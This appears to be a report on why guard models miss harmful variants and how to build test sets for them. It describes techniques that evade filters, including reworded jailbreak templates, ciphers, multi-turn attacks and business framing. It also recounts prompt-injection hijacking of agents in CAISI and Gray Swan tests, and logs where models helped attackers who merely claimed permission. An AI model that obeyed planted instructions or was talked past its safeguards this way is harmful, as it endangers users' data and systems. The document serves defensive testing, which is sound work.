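In all three parts, the average score on prompts was 5 to 6 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English. Tamil and Burmese had the lowest scores. Some models' scores dropped much more than the average. PolyGuard-Qwen 0.5B, a small guard model trained for 17 languages, fell from 91 to 76 on the general part, while Qwen3Guard fell only from 94 to 91.

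Local content affected scores much more than language did. Scores were about 36 points lower on the content-generation prompts than on the general prompts, and the drop was nearly the same in English. The difficult cases required knowledge of what people in a country regard as forbidden or offensive, and even the annotators disagreed about some of them, such as criticism of Thailand's royal family. Local names and places alone did not cause the drop, since most models did very well on the in-the-wild prompts, where the harm was usually plain.

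Part of the 36-point drop could come from the mix of cases. Tasawong and colleagues counted sensitive prompts as safe. The content-generation part has more of these, so a smaller share of its prompts is harmful, which tends to lower the score. They counted sensitive answers as harmful, which should tend to raise the score, yet scores on answers fell by 21 points. The mix alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, though many of the sensitive items would be hard for any filter to judge.

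Translating the bank's English test prompts into Polish would therefore be only a start. A Polish customer might mention a document or family arrangement that has no English equivalent, which the translated prompts would not include.

### Surface cues and narrow training data

The most common explanation for missed variants is that guard models learn which words and phrases usually go with harm rather than how to recognise the harm itself. A filter trained mostly on blunt requests would then do well when tested on blunt requests but miss the same requests in politer language.

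Experiments provide good support for the first half of this explanation, that verdicts depend on surface features. One guard model in the paraphrase study passed the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" but flagged "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", perhaps because of the word "unsafe". The disguised keywords provide broader evidence, since the Granite Guardian models flagged harmless requests once the spelling became strange.

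Llama Guard 3 8B apparently also uses the prompt as a cue when it judges an answer. Tasawong and colleagues gave it the same answers with and without the prompts that had led to them. Where both the prompt and the answer were harmful, it sometimes flagged the prompt but labelled the answer safe. It did this in 16% of the pairs when it had the prompt while judging the answer, and in 26% when it did not. When a harmless prompt led to a harmful answer, it misjudged over 99% of the pairs, often labelling both parts safe. The bank has an output filter to catch such answers.

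There is less direct evidence that narrow training data cause this dependence. Zizzo and colleagues proposed this to explain why defences fail on new jailbreaks. Bassani and Sanchez point out that most available guard models were trained on datasets derived from a single collection, which probably contained no ciphers. Testing the idea properly would require training otherwise identical models on narrow and broad data, which none of these studies did. The paraphrase training comes closest, since it changed the training data and made the models less sensitive to wording. It shows that more varied examples can help, but not that a lack of them caused the original misses.

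### Test items that leak into training

Training on public benchmarks is another possible cause. Once a set of test prompts is on the web, a developer may include it in a guard model's training data, deliberately or by accident. The model can then learn the labels of those prompts and score well on the benchmark even if it has learned little that applies to other prompts.

Young suggests that models may have done worse on new prompts because the public ones had leaked into their training data, but acknowledges that the study cannot prove this. The same pattern could arise because the new prompts are subtler, or because the models were trained on other prompts in the style of the public ones. Young also expects models whose accuracy is stable across instruction templates to cope better with new prompts. Qwen3Guard is a clear exception, since its accuracy varied by only about one point across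 seven templates but dropped more than any other model's on new prompts.

Bassani and Sanchez tested memorisation more directly in a small experiment. They reworded a published jailbreak template, into which a user can insert any request, while keeping its logic. The Granite Guardian models had missed at most 2% of harmful requests in the original template. After the rewording, they missed between 29% and 98%, counting a request as missed if any version of the template got it through. The miss rates of Google's two ShieldGemma models rose from about 30% to 80% and 87%. Bassani and Sanchez conclude that both model families may have been trained on the original template or something similar.

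The results on harmless requests support this conclusion for Granite Guardian. Three of its four models flagged nearly every harmless request inside the original template, and the fourth did so in most versions, which is what we would expect if they had learned to recognise the template itself. ShieldGemma flagged none of the harmless requests, so it must have been responding to more than the template. Rewriting may simply have made the harmful requests harder for it to recognise. Even for Granite Guardian, the experiment suggests that the training data contained a familiar attack template rather than leaked benchmark prompts.

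Leakage is unlikely to explain much of the gap between languages in the Southeast Asian benchmark. It could have inflated the English scores there too, because the general part reuses public English prompts and their translations are new. But the gap was about as large for the in-the-wild prompts, which annotators had newly written in both languages.

To find out whether test items leaked into the guard models' training data, researchers would need to search that data for them, or write new prompts that match the public ones in style and difficulty. Developers often do not release the data, and none of these studies has a matched set of new prompts, so leakage remains a plausible conjecture.

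### Scores near the threshold

A small change in wording can also get a request past a filter because the original scored only just above the threshold. In the bank example, politer wording lowered the score of the request for the neighbour's balance to just below the threshold.

The experiments support this as a partial cause. In the paraphrase study, uncertain verdicts generally flipped far more often than confident "safe" ones. Tasawong and colleagues tried different thresholds for Llama Guard 3 8B and ShieldGemma 9B, and found that the F1 score peaked at about 0.1. At the usual 0.5, these models missed many harmful items that they had scored well above the harmless ones, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them.

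Borderline scores cannot explain all the misses. Rewording also reversed many confident "unsafe" verdicts, although the small groups make the exact share uncertain. Tasawong and colleagues found that three models mostly gave sensitive items, which ought to score near the middle, scores close to one end of the scale or the other. A filter that scores a harmful variant as clearly safe will miss it at almost any workable threshold.

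Making the scores express uncertainty more accurately does not by itself recover missed variants. A common method, temperature scaling, converts a score *p* to its log-odds, divides by a number *T* and converts the result back:

*p*′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*/*T*)), where *z* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Dividing a score's log-odds by *T* = 5 turns 0.9 into about 0.61, which is less extreme but still above 0.5. No score can cross 0.5, because a score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero and dividing by a positive number never changes the sign. Pinneri and Louizos report that scaling cut ShieldGemma's flip rate among uncertain verdicts from 50% to 3%. Their own proof implies that the rate fell only because scaling moved other cases into the uncertain group, since scaling changed no verdicts at a threshold of 0.5.

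### Text that the filter cannot read

A filter can also miss a variant because it can't interpret the text but the main model can. Main models are usually much larger than the guard models in front of them and are trained on far more varied text.

The cipher results strongly support the part of this explanation that concerns the filter. In one cipher, Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged all 100 harmful requests and all 100 harmless ones, while the larger Granite Guardian 3 8B flagged none of them, so neither model's verdicts depended on the content. Bassani and Sanchez rely on earlier research for the other part, that main models can read the same text. They did not send their ciphered requests to a main model, so it is unclear how many would have produced a harmful answer.

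The evidence on languages is indirect but fairly consistent. The Southeast Asian benchmark includes five pairs of models that differ mainly in size, and in every pair the smaller model's score on the general prompts fell more outside English. Llama Guard 3, for example, lost 8.5 points in its 1B version and 3.5 in its 8B version. This would be expected if small filters have learned less of these languages. In Young's English tests, however, the smaller versions of both Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma were more accurate, so a larger filter is not always better.

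Tasawong and colleagues also tested whether filters handle local norms poorly because they lack local knowledge. They told three general-purpose models, acting as filters, to consider the norms of the country concerned. SEA-LION, a model trained on large amounts of Southeast Asian text, gained 7.3 points on prompts in the local languages, while Llama 3.3 lost 2.7 points and GPT-4o lost 1.5. The instruction presumably helps only a model that already knows the local norms. This result is suggestive at best, because the test covered only three models, which differ in many other ways.

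The remedy depends on the cause of the miss. Bassani and Sanchez suggest that cleaning up the input could reduce misses from typos, and an operator could extend this to ciphers by decoding messages before they reach the filter. Neither step would help with a veiled request, where every word is already plain and correctly spelled.

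## How changes of task, conversation and setting affect detection

The tests of wording and language mostly gave guard models one request or answer at a time. A deployed assistant also handles long conversations, documents and tool results, and each industry has its own rules. A bank customer who wants her neighbour's account balance could ask for it in pieces, say that she needs it for an audit, or send the bank a letter that contains hidden instructions for the assistant. In each case, the message that reaches the input filter may look harmless.

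### Requests spread over several messages

Suppose the customer first asks which accounts have an address in her building, then which of them are joint accounts, and finally asks for "the balance on the second one". A filter that judges each message separately never receives the whole request.

*AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, measures how much the missing context affects detection. Its harmful tasks consist of steps that look harmless on their own. When guard models received only the first step, none flagged more than 5% of the tasks. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 4% with one step, 12% with two and 22% with three. With all the steps joined together, it flagged 27%, the highest rate of any model, and three sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged 15% to 17%.

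The misses on first steps are hardly errors, because a filter that flagged them would also flag ordinary work that begins the same way. The misses on complete tasks are more worrying, because the text contained the whole plan. But the guard models classified only written descriptions, so a check on tool use might still stop some of these tasks once the agent starts to act.

Guard models that do similarly well on synthetic conversations can differ widely on conversations written by people. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compares guard models by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful conversation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect filter has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard 3 1B and Qwen3Guard both scored close to 1 on synthetic conversations. On conversations written by people, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997, but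 Llama Guard fell to 0.695.

Testing on synthetic conversations can also understate false alarms. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) examines a detector designed for single prompts, which checks whether a text affects a model's internal signals in the way that known unsafe prompts do. The detector's AUROC was 0.98 when the harmless conversations were synthetic but 0.76 when they were real chats. A threshold chosen on the synthetic data flagged more than 90% of the real harmless chats. On real chats, the detector worked best when it scored one turn at a time, so giving a filter more of the conversation does not always help.

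In *GuardSet-X*, guard models usually did better on conversations than on single statements or requests. Of the 14 models compared, 12 had a higher F1 score on conversations about code, and 13 did on conversations about cybersecurity. The models received the conversation, including the assistant's replies, so they had more evidence of what the user wanted than a filter that gets one message at a time.

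### Cisco's comparison of single prompts and conversations

A conversation also lets an attacker try again after a refusal. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a report for Cisco, compared 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, and together the models faced 6,986 attacks in conversations where the attacker could adapt to the replies. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% on single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% in conversations. The table shows results for eight of the models.

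| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

A buyer who looked only at single prompts would choose Gemini 3 Pro over Nova 2 Lite, although Nova 2 Lite did far better in conversations. The two versions of Grok are the same model with one setting changed, which halved the success rate in conversations. An operator who changes such a setting therefore needs to test the system again.

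The difference between the columns reflects more than the extra turns. Cisco's researchers chose the prompts partly because they often succeed, while the attacks in conversations used other strategies, such as role-play. This may help explain why all three of Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations. The rates also count individual attacks, and there were nearly five per conversation. An attacker who fails four times and succeeds once has a success rate of 20% but still gets the forbidden result, so the share of conversations with a successful attack could be higher than the table suggests.

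Conley and Chang tested the models without the content filters that a finished product might have, so their figures are not detection rates. The figures still matter to a filter's operator because a main model that refuses nearly every prompt sent on its own may refuse less often when the user persists. More of the requests that the filter misses would then succeed.

Cisco sells security products, so it benefits commercially from evidence that models fail under pressure. In guidance for its customers, Cisco also says it works with Anthropic on the Mythos Preview model and has access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and the report ranks other models from both companies. Conley and Chang took the success labels from Cisco's existing data without rechecking them, which is another reason to repeat the work independently.

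An earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, had a more uniform result. VentureBeat reports that attacks succeeded two to ten times as often in conversations as in single prompts.

### Harmful tasks presented as routine work

Some harmful requests can get past a guard model in a single message because they sound like part of a job. Of the new prompts Young wrote, 28 use business language and 47 use research language. On average, the ten guard models let through 87% of the business prompts and 74% of the research prompts. Even the best model caught only a quarter of the business prompts. For blunt requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection, the average miss rate ranged from 8% to 24% by category.

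Doubtful labels probably inflate these rates too. One of Young's disguised attacks is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information). Most people who ask this want to protect themselves.

It is often impossible to tell from the text alone whether a request is harmful. A request to the bank's assistant for the balances of ten accounts "for the quarterly audit" is legitimate if it comes from an auditor but forbidden if it comes from a customer. It is therefore better to enforce the rule with a check on the account lookup than with a filter on the message.

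### Rules that differ by trade

A filter can also miss a request because the request breaks a rule that the filter does not cover. GuardSet-X, also called Poly-Guard, tests guard models on rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation, such as the EU's data protection law. The finance rules come from bodies such as the US Treasury and cover topics such as insider trading and money laundering.

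The researchers made the cases in four steps:

1. A software agent collected the documents. A language model then extracted specific prohibitions and grouped them into more than 400 risk categories.
2. Language models with weak safety training wrote examples that broke each rule, some openly and some subtly.
3. A language model changed each example as little as possible to make it harmless, for instance by turning a request for help with plagiarism into one about preventing it.
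4. The researchers had the examples expanded into statements, questions, instructions and conversations.

The resulting set has over 100,000 cases, about half of them harmful. The rest are benign counterparts, so a filter can't do well just by flagging alarming words. But the labels depend on language models having followed their instructions, and some of the supposedly harmless versions may still be harmful.

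The main measure is again the F1 score, calculated from precision *P* and recall *R* (the detection rate):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Low precision or low recall pulls down the F1 score. A filter with perfect precision that catches only 10% of harmful cases has an F1 of 0.18. On a test set where half the cases are harmful, a filter that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67.

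GuardSet-X reports an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation under Instagram's rules. The detailed results for the 19 guard models average lower, at about 0.64 and 0.24, but the gap is similar. No model scored above 0.60 on identity misrepresentation, so a filter that flagged every case would have scored higher than all of them.

Such a low score may reflect which harms the models were set up to detect rather than how well they can interpret the cases. The researchers used each model in its default configuration, so most of the models probably applied their own built-in lists of harms. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught about 13% of the harmful cases from messaging platforms but almost none in finance, presumably because its list doesn't include financial misconduct. An operator may be able to add the missing rule to a guard model's instructions,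 but would then have to test whether the model follows it.

F1 can also overrate a filter that guesses. GuardSet-X reports a higher average F1 for Llama Guard 3 1B than for the 8B version (0.485 against 0.423) and takes this as evidence that smaller models sometimes do better. But the published scores imply that the 1B model's precision was close to 50% in every domain, which is what random flagging would produce when half the cases are harmful. The 1B model scored higher because it flagged more cases, although it could barely tell harmful ones from harmless ones.

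### Guard models under attack

The researchers also attacked the five strongest guard models by adding text meant to mislead the filter and refining that text with an automated process. They used only cases that all five models had flagged before the attack. GuardSet-X uses the term "attack success rate" for the share of these cases that then got past the filter, although the test had no main model that might have refused them. The table compares this rate with the share of unaltered harmful cases that each model caught in two of the domains.

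| Guard model | Detection rate, finance | Detection rate, code | Flagged cases that passed after the attack, all domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77.1% | 50.3% | 19.8% |
| LLM Guard (using GPT-4o) | 75.6% | 33.1% | 64.5% |
| Aegis Defensive | 60.9% | 56.1% | 67.7% |
| MDJudge 2 | 62.8% | 45.0% | 77.6% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 74.3% | 50.9% | 92.8% |

A bank that tested only unaltered finance cases would find little difference between WildGuard and Granite Guardian 5B. Under attack, WildGuard let through 4% of the finance cases it had previously flagged, while Granite Guardian let through 84% of those it had flagged.

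The guard models caught a larger share of attacks when the harm was more serious. Among the rules from the EU's AI Act, attacks succeeded less often on practices that the law bans outright, and WildGuard caught almost all of those attacks.

### Conflicting results for Granite Guardian 5B

A Granite model of this size looks much better in Young's study. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop in accuracy between public and new prompts, 6.5 points, and Young suggests that it may suit operators who expect unfamiliar attacks. GuardSet-X gives no version number for its 5B model, but it is probably the same one, because 3.2 is the only version with a 5B model in the studies described so far.

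The results conflict less than they seem to. Young's 5B model classified only 56.2% of the public prompts correctly, so its accuracy had little room to fall. GuardSet-X attacked only cases that its 5B model had already caught, so the detection rate before the attack was 100% by design.

A small gap is therefore weak evidence of a good filter. A filter that catches 90 of 100 old requests and 60 of 100 new ones has a gap of 30 points, but it stops more new requests than a filter that catches 50 and 47, which has a gap of only 3. A filter that flagged half of all messages at random would also have a small gap, because it would catch old and new requests equally often. In Young's tests, the two models with the smallest gaps, Granite Guardian 3.2 5B and Llama Guard 3 1B, also did worst on harmless prompts. They judged 66% and 64% of these correctly, while every other model scored at least 88%.

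The tests also alter prompts in different ways. Young's new prompts hide the harm in ordinary professional language, while the attacks in GuardSet-X leave the harmful text in place and add material aimed at the filter. A guard model could catch one kind of change and miss the other, so an operator has to consider which is more likely. Attackers have many chances to experiment with the filter on a public chat assistant, so the poor result in GuardSet-X is hard to dismiss there.

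Even without attacks, the studies rate the 5B model differently. It was among the five strongest of 19 in GuardSet-X but seventh of ten in Young's overall ranking. The difference may be due to the choice of cases or to how Young ran the model, since it answered some requests instead of labelling them. It could also be due to the model versions, if they differ.

### Instructions hidden in documents and tool results

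In ShadowLeak, the harmful instructions arrived in an email, while the user asked only for an ordinary report. A filter on the user's message would have had nothing to flag. To catch such an attack, a guardrail has to examine what the agent reads or is about to do.

CAISI, the US government centre that also tested Fable 5's safeguards, measured how often this kind of attack hijacks an agent. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) covers its tests on agents all running the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public framework in which an agent does a legitimate task, such as handling email, and comes across planted instructions. An attack succeeds if the agent carries them out.

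The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this particular model, using some of the office tasks and setting others aside for testing. On the tasks set aside, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, messaging and banking settings. Testing only the old attacks would have made the agent look much safer than it was.

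Success also depended on what the planted instructions asked for. CAISI compared five tasks and found an average success rate of 57%. The agent often downloaded and ran a malicious program, but it seldom completed a longer task of stealing files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom demand. The average gives all five tasks equal weight, including one that only sends a harmless email to a stranger. CAISI therefore recommends also looking at each task separately and considering how much damage it would do.

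When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have worked. The rate reached only 80% because some attacks failed nearly every time while others worked readily, a difference the 57% average hides.

A larger 2026 study, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, covers 13 newer models in a public contest run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents and succeeded at least once against each model. They found far more successful attacks against some models than others, and more capable models were not consistently safer.

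Some families of attack worked across several models and settings. Gray Swan re-ran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while attacks that had worked on weaker models seldom worked on stronger ones. An operator who tests a strong system with attacks that worked on a weak one may therefore see few succeed, yet learn little about how the system handles attacks written for it.

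## Building a set of variants from a known exploit

Attacks written for other systems may reveal little about the bank's assistant, so its testers have to build their own. They already have one working exploit, the message from the supposed daughter. Turning it into a test set takes six steps: stating the forbidden result, choosing seeds, listing what can vary, generating variants, checking that each one is still a request for the same thing, and removing near-duplicates.

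### The forbidden result

A good starting point is a rule that describes what must never happen, such as "No customer receives data about an account that she neither holds nor has authority over." A test of this rule fails whenever the data reach the wrong person, whatever the customer wrote. "The assistant must not believe customers who claim to be relatives" would be a poor starting point, because it describes only one technique.

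In the ShadowLeak case, a test for changed links would have missed ZombieAgent. A test for private data reaching a stranger's server could have caught it, provided the testers also tried ZombieAgent's route. Testers therefore need to state clearly which result they are testing for and try many ways to reach it.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AuraForge*, apply this idea to programs written by AI coding agents. Their system generates security tests in two stages:

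1. One AI agent reads the public record of a past vulnerability and writes an invariant, an effect that must always hold. It then lists attacks that would violate the invariant through different entry points, input encodings and paths through the code. It leaves out possible defences, because naming one could steer the tests towards it.
2. A second agent writes tests that carry out these attacks and check whether they take effect. The system accepts the tests only if at least one fails on the vulnerable program and passes on the repaired one.

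The team used 2,450 solutions from coding agents to compare these tests with ones written by the programs' human maintainers. Both sets rejected just over 98% of the vulnerable solutions, but the human tests rejected 16.7% of the secure ones, compared with 2.8% for the generated tests. Most of the difference came from human tests that required some detail of the original repair. For example, a test that requires an error message will reject a program that blocks intruders by redirecting them.

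The human tests missed 30 vulnerable solutions, 23 of them because they tried only one input or path. The generated tests missed 25, none because of an untried path. Both detection rates may be too high, because Wang and colleagues assumed that any verdict the two sets of tests shared was correct, and so counted a solution as secure when both sets missed its flaw.

The comparison applies to guardrails only by analogy, because a program either lets an intruder in or doesn't, while an assistant might disclose a balance approximately, as "a little over four thousand". The bank can make its check more exact by giving the neighbour's account an unusual balance in a test copy of the system, then looking for that figure in answers and tool calls. Someone still has to read the answers to catch vaguer disclosures.

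A vendor's own promises are another source of forbidden results. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) present LEST, a method that starts from such promises. They found 56 safety claims in the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the developers' documents describing each model's behaviour and test results. Only 29 could be tested by sending prompts to the model. Most of the rest concerned internal behaviour or tests that outsiders cannot repeat, and six concerned a single component or configuration in isolation.

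The team then searched SORRY-Bench, a public collection of unsafe requests, for prompts to test the 29 claims. They selected 97 prompts about self-harm, violence and bias, the same subjects as the claims, but these covered only 17 of the 29. So a benchmark can have a "self-harm" category but no prompt that tests a particular claim about self-harm. LEST reports such claims as "not covered", separately from claims that it tested without finding a counterexample. A bank could sort a filter vendor's claims in the same way, and could test more of them if it can send text directly to the filter.

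### Seeds from real attacks

If every variant came from the daughter's message, the set would share that message's peculiarities. Testers can also start from examples in customer complaints, earlier incidents and attacks on similar products. They should run each example with the filter off to confirm that it produces the forbidden result.

Records of what attackers type are rare. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, published an analysis of some in August 2026, *Keep going bro you've got this*. It covers prompt histories that hackers accidentally exposed online from their copies of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

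Attackers usually just claimed "I'm allowed to do this" and the model complied, according to a Cisco Talos passage quoted in IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*. Talos found no sophisticated encoding. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* describes other common methods. Attackers split a job into harmless-looking parts or presented it as a security competition, and some stored a general statement of permission where the assistant would read it in every session.

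These findings suggest that most of the bank's seeds should be in plain language, with only a minority using ciphers or elaborate disguises. In one seed, a customer might claim to be her neighbour's accountant. In another, a customer might ask for the data piece by piece over several days.

The bank should still include disguised requests, because the logs are not a representative sample. They come from people who left their records exposed, and they concern hacking rather than bank accounts. Those attackers also had little reason to try anything harder while simple claims worked. If the bank's filter starts blocking such claims, the bank's attackers may change their methods. The bank might therefore write 15 of its 20 seeds in plain language, use the other five for disguised requests, and report results for the two groups separately.

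### Metamorphic relations

Testers next decide which changes to make to the seeds. For each change, they need a metamorphic relation, which is a rule for how the verdict should behave when the input changes in that way. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, traces this kind of testing to a 1998 proposal for software whose correct output is hard to know in advance. For example, a tester may not know the square of a large number but does know that its negative must have the same square.

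For a filter, let *g*(*x*) be 1 if it flags the text *x* and 0 if it lets it through. If a change *T* leaves the forbidden result the same, the relation is:

if *g*(*x*) = 1, then *g*(*T*(*x*)) = 1

Translating the daughter's message into Polish should not change the filter's verdict. Some other edits should change it. If the message asks for the sender's own balance instead of her mother's, the filter should let it through.

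The main advantage is that a tester can write the relation once and apply it to thousands of seeds without labelling each new message. But a relation only reveals inconsistency, so if the filter misses both the seed and its translation, the test passes. Testers therefore also need to know the correct verdict on each seed.

Another team, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), used this method on social media moderation software in *MTTM*. Three people read 2,000 real messages in English and Chinese and judged 1,476 to be toxic. As in the hackers' logs, few of these (121) seemed to have been altered to evade moderation.

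The researchers derived eleven relations from the 121 altered messages. Six change individual characters, four change words, and one surrounds a toxic sentence with harmless ones. The most common change, replacing a word with one that sounds similar, appeared in 36% of the altered messages, and the rarest appeared in one message. The relations reflect real behaviour, but a sample this small could easily have missed other methods.

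The researchers applied the relations to texts that each service had already flagged and measured the error-finding rate, which is the share of altered texts that the service no longer flagged. The table gives some of the results for abusive language.

| Change | Google | Baidu | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviations | 83.9% | 22.7% | 63.4% |
| Similar-sounding words | 73.4% | 26.8% | 77.4% |
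| Words from another language | 57.7% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Spaces inside words | 68.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmless text around the toxic sentence | 41.7% | 24.7% | 0.0% |

A tester who tried only spaces would have rated Huawei's service perfect, but three of the other changes defeated it more than 60% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commercial services clean up some kinds of altered text before classifying it.

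The 83.9% figure may be too high, because reducing an insult to its initials could leave some messages that a human reader would not recognise as toxic. Two people rated a sample of the altered texts at an average of 4.51 out of 5 for toxicity, but the paper does not break this down by type of change.

The same team later studied text inside images, which matters to the bank because customers can upload photographed letters. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) derived 21 relations from 240 altered images and reported a highest error-finding rate of 100%.

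### Retraining on the failures

The MTTM study also tried to repair a filter. The researchers trained a model to detect abusive language, collected 300 altered texts that had fooled it, and retrained it with those texts labelled as toxic. Retraining cut error-finding rates from between 12.0% and 81.4% to between 0% and 5.9%. Accuracy on unaltered texts hardly changed, at 91.2% compared with 91.5%.

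This is good evidence that a few examples can fix known weaknesses, at least in that model. It doesn't show that the repair works on new weaknesses, because the retest used the same relations as the original test and the paper reports no results for a relation kept out of training. The software also altered only 20 words that were especially common in each toxic dataset, so the model may have learned disguised spellings of those words.

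A stricter experiment would hold out each of the eleven relations in turn, training on the other ten and testing on the one held out. It would also alter some harmless texts, because all 300 added examples were toxic and the model could have learned to flag any strange spelling. Some Granite Guardian models similarly flagged harmless requests with disguised words.

### Starting from a list of abilities

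A different approach is to list what a filter should be able to do, then write test cases for each ability. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) lists 29 abilities that a hate speech filter needs, based on earlier research and interviews with people from civil society groups. The test cases, which annotators checked, revealed serious weaknesses in two widely used commercial models.

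*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the approach to ten languages. Its tests include messages that quote hate speech to oppose it, which a filter should allow. The researchers dropped two of the original tests, on reclaimed slurs and slurs with an innocent second meaning, because most of the languages had no direct equivalent.

Each HateCheck case has its own label, so the tests can reveal a weakness even if the filter fails on every form of a request, but someone has to write and check every case. The bank could write such cases for a short list of essential abilities, such as distinguishing a customer's own account from someone else's, and then use metamorphic relations to generate more cases from them.

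### Combining the changes

Single changes may not be enough, because a filter might handle Polish messages and emails well but fail on Polish emails. Suppose the bank chooses five factors, with their values numbered from zero:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Data requested | 0 balance, 1 payments, 2 address, 3 phone number, 4 salary, 5 loans, 6 card limit, 7 joint holders |
| Phrasing | 0 blunt, 1 polite, 2 claims to be family, 3 claims to be an auditor, 4 hypothetical question |
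| Language | 0 English, 1 Polish, 2 German, 3 Ukrainian |
| Position | 0 first message, 1 after harmless messages, 2 after a refusal |
| Channel | 0 chat, 1 email, 2 uploaded document |

These make 8 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 1,440 combinations. A computer could run them all quickly, but a person who spent two minutes checking each message would need 48 hours to check them all.

A cheaper design includes every pair of values at least once. Each of the eight request types has to appear with each of the five phrasings, so the design needs at least 40 tests. In this case, 40 are also enough. Let *a* be the number of the request type and *b* the number of the phrasing. The testers write one message for every combination of *a* and *b*, and choose the other values by taking remainders:

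- language = remainder of (*a* + *b*) / 4
- position = remainder of (*a* + *b*) / 3
- channel = remainder of (*a* + 2*b*) / 3

For example, when an auditor (*b* = 3) asks for an address (*a* = 2), the request is in Polish, comes after a refusal, and appears in an uploaded document.

Suppose the filter has a weakness that depends on three factors together: it misses Polish emails from people claiming to be auditors. The 40 tests contain two auditor messages in Polish, one in the chat and one in a document. They also contain three auditor emails, in English, German and Ukrainian, and three Polish emails with other phrasings. The filter catches all of these, and no test combines all three factors, so the weakness goes unnoticed. Phrasing, language and channel alone make 60 combinations, so 40 tests can't include them all.

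Covering every triple would expose this weakness but takes at least 8 × 5 × 4 = 160 tests, and covering every combination of four values takes at least 480. If the bank can run only 40 tests, it can add a few triples it has particular reason to worry about.

How many factors to combine in the variants depends on how many a typical failure involves. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes the agency's studies from 1999 to 2004, which found that one or two factors caused most software failures. Failures involving three or more factors were progressively rarer, and nearly all failures involved no more than six. NIST therefore recommends covering combinations of four to six factors where strong assurance is needed. An archived page, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, cites six studies in which the most complex failures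 involved four to six factors, but calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive".

These findings concern ordinary software and may not fully apply to language models. A program might fail whenever altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2, so one test with those values will reveal the fault. A guard model responds to the whole text, so it may flag one Polish email from a supposed auditor and miss another with slightly different wording, even though both have the same five values. The bank should therefore write several messages for each combination it tests, and should not treat 40 blocked messages as proof that every pair is safe.

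The MTTM results are only slightly informative on this point. The researchers combined a random character change with a random word change and tested the combination on ten pairings of software and type of toxic content. In three pairings, the combination had a higher error-finding rate than the best single change. Combinations can find additional failures, but in that study one well-chosen change often did at least as well as a random pair.

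### Templates, language models and human testers

The design specifies what each message should contain, but someone or something still has to write it.

| Method | Cost | Variety | Mislabelled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates and rules | Very low once written | Only changes the testers thought of | Few with checked templates, more with automatic word substitution |
| Language model | Low to write, higher to check | Wider, but with recurring phrases | Often many, depending on the change |
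| Human testers | High | Widest, including local references and new tactics | Usually fewest, though people disagree on borderline cases |

A template such as "I am her [relative] and need her [data] to [purpose]" produces 240 messages when filled in with six relatives, eight kinds of data and five purposes. These messages take almost no effort to write, but a filter that has learned the sentence pattern could catch all 240 and still miss the same request worded differently.

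Rules that alter existing text are also fast. MTTM queried the filter once per test case, while two programs that searched for successful changes by querying the filter repeatedly took roughly 70 and 600 times as long. LEST combined six simple rules with a small paraphrasing model and produced over 11,000 reasonably distinct variants in five 20-minute runs, but the reviewers found only two thirds of a sample of 150 understandable.

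A language model can write more natural messages and adapt them to a situation. The AuraForge results suggest that models can also write good tests when they have a clear statement of the forbidden result and a way to run the tests. Paraphrasing is less dependable. Pinneri and Louizos found that some of their paraphrases changed the meaning. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may also refuse to write the variants, or make them milder without saying so.

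Human testers are most useful where meaning is subtle. Bassani and Sanchez had to write their veiled requests by hand, and the Southeast Asian benchmark needed native speakers to provide examples of local harms. People can also respond to what the filter does, as the participants in Gray Swan's contest did.

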